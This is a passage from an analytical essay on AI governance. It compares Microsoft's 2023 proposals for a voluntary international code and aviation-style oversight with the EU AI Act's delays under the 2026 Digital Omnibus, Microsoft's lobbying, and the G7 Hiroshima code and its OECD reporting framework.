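It was not always clear which systems the law covered, because a program that runs a grid efficiently is not obviously a "safety component". The EU changed the definition in 2026 through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The new text, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes AI systems used only for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation or automation. It still covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, which should include the program that runs the grid. The Commission has also issued draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss'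 *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

The Omnibus made part of Article 15 easier to satisfy without changing the wording of Articles 14 or 15. An AI system that meets certain conditions under the EU's law on the cybersecurity of digital products will count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

It also postponed the duties themselves. The deadline for uses including critical infrastructure moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to a table by the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, will apply from 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the bodies needed to apply the law. The standards organisations had missed deadlines in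 April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing by its research service.

In June 2023, Smith urged governments and companies to introduce safety brakes before the AI Act came into force, partly through a voluntary G7 code. Under the new timetable, the act's requirements for critical infrastructure will start to apply almost four and a half years after his appeal.

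## A voluntary international code and its relation to binding law

Smith also wanted governments to agree on a code of conduct for AI companies before their own laws took effect. In the June paper he named the EU, the United States and the other members of the G7, together with India and Indonesia. As Smith outlined it, the code should:

- build on the principles for trustworthy AI of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, which had adopted them in 2019;
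- give developers a way to attest that their systems are safe, measured against internationally agreed standards;
- provide for mutual recognition, so that a system certified as safe in one country could count as safe in the others.

He presented the code as an interim solution until laws such as the AI Act applied, and as a step towards principles that states and companies could share. He also suggested that it include a database of high-risk systems like the one in the AI Act. In his interview with Pitchers, he advised governments to start with "the eight or ten things that matter most" and expand from there.

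### The two efforts Microsoft endorsed

The EU-US Trade and Technology Council is a forum in which senior European and American officials coordinate policy. After it met in Luleå, Sweden, on 31 May 2023, Margrethe Vestager of the European Commission announced that the EU and US were drawing up a voluntary code for AI. According to The Independent's *US, Europe working on voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023), she expected a draft within weeks. She said that the AI Act would not take effect for two to three years even "in the best possible case", and that the code would bridge the gap.

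The AI section of the official *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2023), published by the Office of the US Trade Representative, does not mention a code. It describes expert groups working on standards and risk measurement, and a list of 65 AI terms that includes some shared definitions.

The other effort was the Hiroshima AI process, which the G7 began at its summit in Japan that May. In the sentence Smith quoted from their statement, the G7 leaders committed to "advance international discussions" but did not promise to write a code. However, the finished transatlantic code would go to them as a joint proposal, according to Inside Privacy's *EU and US Lawmakers Agree to Draft AI Code of Conduct* (2023).

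### A code, mutual recognition and an agency

The June paper moves quickly between a voluntary code, mutual recognition and new international agencies. Suppose a Canadian company makes an AI system that reads X-rays and wants to sell it in France.

If the company has only signed a voluntary code, it has promised to test the system and perhaps to publish the results. The code imposes no legal penalty for breaking that promise, and France still applies its own rules in full.

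Under a mutual recognition agreement, Canada and the EU would accept each other's certificates for this kind of product. An approved body in Canada would assess the system, and the company could then sell it in France without a second assessment. Such an agreement binds governments as well as companies. The EU and the United States already had agreements of this kind for the manufacture of medicines and for marine equipment, and the US Trade Representative reported that they had just extended and updated them.

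An international agency is an organisation that states set up to do a continuing job, such as writing standards. Some agencies can send inspectors, while others can only publish advice, and not all of them certify things.

A voluntary code can prepare for mutual recognition but cannot establish it. Recognition requires a certificate that other governments are willing to trust, rather than a developer's assurance that its own system is safe, and a law that gives the certificate some effect.

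The AI Act leaves room for this. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a book of essays on international institutions with a foreword by Smith and a colleague, points to a clause that allows testing bodies outside the EU to have a role if they meet the act's requirements and the EU has an agreement with their country. However, the act requires no outside certificate for AI in critical infrastructure or for general-purpose models. These are the two areas where Smith most wanted common rules, and another country would have no certificates to recognise in either.

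### How aviation does it

Smith's favourite precedent was the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states. He wrote that its common standards allow an aircraft to fly from Brussels to New York without a refit. He told Kahn and other reporters that testing an aircraft during design and monitoring it afterwards was "very similar" to what people were proposing for foundation models.

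ICAO sets standards, but it does not certify aircraft. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty that created it, divides the work as follows, in the text that PacLII, an online law library for the Pacific islands, reproduces:

- The state where an aircraft is registered issues its certificate of airworthiness, or validates one.
- Other member states must recognise the certificate if the requirements behind it are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards.
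- A state that departs from a standard must notify ICAO, which informs the other members.
- An aircraft whose certificate records that it falls short of a standard may fly abroad only with the permission of the states it enters.

The aviation lawyers David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz explain in a chapter of Microsoft's book how ICAO adopts a standard. A panel of specialists drafts it, a 19-member commission reviews it, and two thirds of ICAO's 36-member Council must approve it. It takes effect unless a majority of member states object. Each state then writes it into national law, a step ICAO calls a "sovereign regulatory responsibility".

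States also handle enforcement. After the Boeing 737 MAX proved unsafe, individual countries had to ground it. The US Federal Aviation Administration audits other countries' regulators, and in May 2021 it found that Mexico did not meet ICAO standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until September 2023. The system works partly because a country with a large market can refuse to trust another country's certificates, which costs airlines money.

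This arrangement could work for AI only if governments had already agreed on a minimum standard, had authorities able to test against it, and could check one another's authorities. In June 2023 they had none of these for frontier models. A year later, Microsoft still described the science of evaluating AI as "unsettled". Governments also disagreed on which models needed attention. The United States set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations of training compute and the EU set its at 10²⁵, so a developer that used 3×10²⁵ would have had to notify the EU but not the United States. Officials can also inspect an aircraft when it lands, whereas people can use an AI model over the internet in a country whose regulator has never examined it.

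The comparison is still useful for showing how the work could be divided, and Microsoft developed it in a 2024 book. Under the book's proposal, a network of national AI safety institutes would write the standards, each government would approve its own developers, and other governments could recognise that approval. Data centres would need a licence and would have to check that the developers they served had been through the approval process. This is more precise than anything in the June paper. In the same book, Microsoft stops looking for a single best precedent and considers which functions of several institutions AI might need.

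Kahn was interested in how the aviation comparison affected the tone of the debate. Sam Altman and the AI researcher Gary Marcus had suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which brings mushroom clouds to mind, while civil aviation "sounds fairly innocuous". In practice, the nuclear agency inspects the materials that states declare, and a violation can go to the UN Security Council, while ICAO audits its members but leaves penalties to them. A government or company that chooses the aviation model is therefore also choosing lighter international supervision.

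Kahn thought that few companies can compete in selling airliners partly because the standards are hard to meet. Airliners are expensive to develop under any rules, so the standards cannot be the whole explanation.

### Putting a licence in a voluntary code

Smith's plan to include licences for models in a voluntary code seems contradictory, because a licence that developers are free to ignore only signals approval.

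The June paper avoids the contradiction by making the code voluntary for states rather than companies. As with many treaties, a government could stay out, but once it had joined and written the code into national law, developers under that law would need the licence.

The timing is harder to defend. Smith wanted the code to help before the AI Act applied, but nobody could require a licence until a parliament had created one and an authority had the staff to judge applications. Until then, companies could voluntarily run the same tests under the code, but no official could stop a release if the results were bad.

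If the EU had signed Smith's code after finishing an AI Act without licences for models, it would have had to either reopen that law or break its commitment to the code. The June paper does not address this further difficulty.

Aviation has a voluntary scheme that becomes compulsory. The EU lost patience with ICAO's slow progress on aircraft emissions and designed its own trading scheme to cover foreign airlines. ICAO's compromise was a carbon-offsetting scheme that is voluntary for countries until the end of 2026 and mandatory from 2027. Heffernan and Schwartz report that China and Russia would not commit to the voluntary phase but said they would take part in the mandatory one. A voluntary phase can thus miss some of the countries that matter most, but this one at least had an end date, which Smith did not propose for his code.

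### Microsoft's lobbying on the AI Act

A common objection to voluntary codes is that they give governments a reason to delay legislation or accept weaker laws. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, published during the trilogue, makes this case against the large technology companies. The Observatory is a hostile source because it campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, but it relied on documents it had obtained through freedom of information requests, including position papers Microsoft had sent to EU governments.

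Microsoft's position changed over the year before the AI Act was agreed. In 2022 it co-signed an industry letter whose signatories saw "no need for the AI Act to have a specific section" on general-purpose AI. They argued that providers could not predict every use customers would find for their software. Microsoft declined to comment when Perrigo asked about its lobbying.

In March 2023, according to minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained, Microsoft told the Commission that regulation should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, told Corporate Europe Observatory that Microsoft staff she met that month had pushed for voluntary rather than mandatory commitments. Her statement is the most direct evidence that Microsoft wanted voluntary commitments instead of law, but it is one opponent's account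 of a meeting three months before the June paper.

During the trilogue, Microsoft preferred Parliament's approach over the Council's, which it thought would treat too many harmless systems as high-risk. But it asked governments to drop the references to independent experts from the duties for foundation models, and to exempt models not on the market. It called the duty to disclose copyrighted training material "disproportionate and burdensome". In a paper dated 13 October 2023, it argued that the rules should cover "only the most capable category of models".

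Smith had told Pitchers that he expected the code to become mandatory once governments had got it right, and this was his reply to the general charge. The October position also fits the June paper's focus on highly capable models.

Corporate Europe Observatory instead inferred from the October paper that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the talks, because the press did not report until 17 October that negotiators were considering a special tier for the most capable models. The group may be right, but Smith had been publicly asking for a tier of this kind since May, so Microsoft did not need inside knowledge to ask for it again.

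The request about independent experts is much harder to reconcile with what Smith had said. He asked for outside testing in May and suggested third-party audits in June, but a few months later his company wanted outside experts removed from the binding text. Microsoft may have resisted partly because Parliament's draft also covered small models. It could still have asked to keep the experts for the most capable models, but the passages the group quotes contain no such request.

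Microsoft's positions on transparency may also conflict. Smith had fully supported telling people when they are dealing with an AI system. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft later wanted the transparency rules to apply only to "image, audio and video", which would leave out chatbots that write text. But the quotation is short and could refer to labels on AI-made content rather than to telling users that they are dealing with AI.

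Industry had better access to the Commission than its critics did. The group counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, of which 84 were with companies and trade associations and 12 with civil society. How much this access changed the law is less clear, because France, Germany and Italy also opposed strict rules for foundation models, and France had its own AI industry to protect. The group concluded too early that big technology companies had "largely succeeded" in keeping out the necessary requirements, since the final law did put duties on these models. The EU institutions agreed on the law in December 2023, two months after the G7 published its code, so the code delayed the law only briefly, if at all.

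The dispute returned in 2026 with the Digital Omnibus. That January, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl attributed the package largely to lobbying by technology companies. Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU* lists Microsoft among the companies it invited to answer the allegations and records no response. The EU gave delays in technical standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

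### What the G7 agreed

In October 2023 the G7 published the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. It contains 11 actions for developers, close to the "eight or ten things" Smith had recommended. These include testing for dangerous abilities, watching for misuse after release, publishing reports on what their systems can and cannot do, protecting model weights from theft, and helping users identify AI-made content. The G7 leaders (2023) welcomed the code and promised to keep it up to date.

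The code builds on the OECD principles, as Smith had wanted, and recommends that testing include "independent external" tests. That same autumn, Microsoft was asking EU governments to remove independent experts from the AI Act. This contrast supports the critics better than anything in the 2022 letter because it concerns the same safeguard in a voluntary text and a binding one.

The G7 code does not include licences or mutual recognition. It also does not include safety brakes, although its list of risks includes AI that can interfere with critical infrastructure. States did not promise to write the code's actions into law. The G7 left each jurisdiction free to take its own approach and asked organisations to follow the code while governments developed "more enduring" rules.

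The G7 code seems to have replaced the separate transatlantic code. In April 2024, according to The White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024), the council was encouraging American and European developers to apply the G7 code. Support also spread beyond the G7 that May, when 49 countries formed a Hiroshima "Friends Group."

### Reporting under the code

The G7 had promised to develop ways of monitoring whether companies kept to the code. In February 2025, the OECD launched a questionnaire for this purpose, based on the code's 11 actions. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic each filed one in April 2025.

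In May 2026 the OECD introduced a simpler version for smaller organisations. It has different questions for model developers, application developers and deployers, which is similar to Smith's idea that a company's duties should depend on its place in the technology. More than 50 organisations pledged to use it, according to OECD (2026).

By 19 November 2026 the OECD's public list contained 60 reports, 35 of them from that year. Several organisations had filed more than once. Microsoft's second report appeared on 2 October, and a Korean preparatory school had also filed twice. The French developer Mistral had pledged to report but was not yet on the list. Smith had wanted to add India and Indonesia to the G7. The list included the Indian technology company Infosys but no organisations from Indonesia or China.

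The list makes it easier to compare what companies say about their own practices, but it is a weak form of the attestation Smith had in mind. The OECD does not check the reports before publishing them, and it states that taking part neither certifies compliance with the code nor counts as equivalent to any other framework.

Those terms rule out using a report as the basis for mutual recognition. In 2024 Microsoft hoped the reporting system could help governments move towards mutual recognition, but the Hiroshima process has not produced it. A company that has filed a report still has to satisfy the AI Act separately in Europe. The Friends Group adopted an action plan for 2026 at a meeting in Tokyo in March, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Hiroshima AI Process*, and the G7 code remains voluntary.
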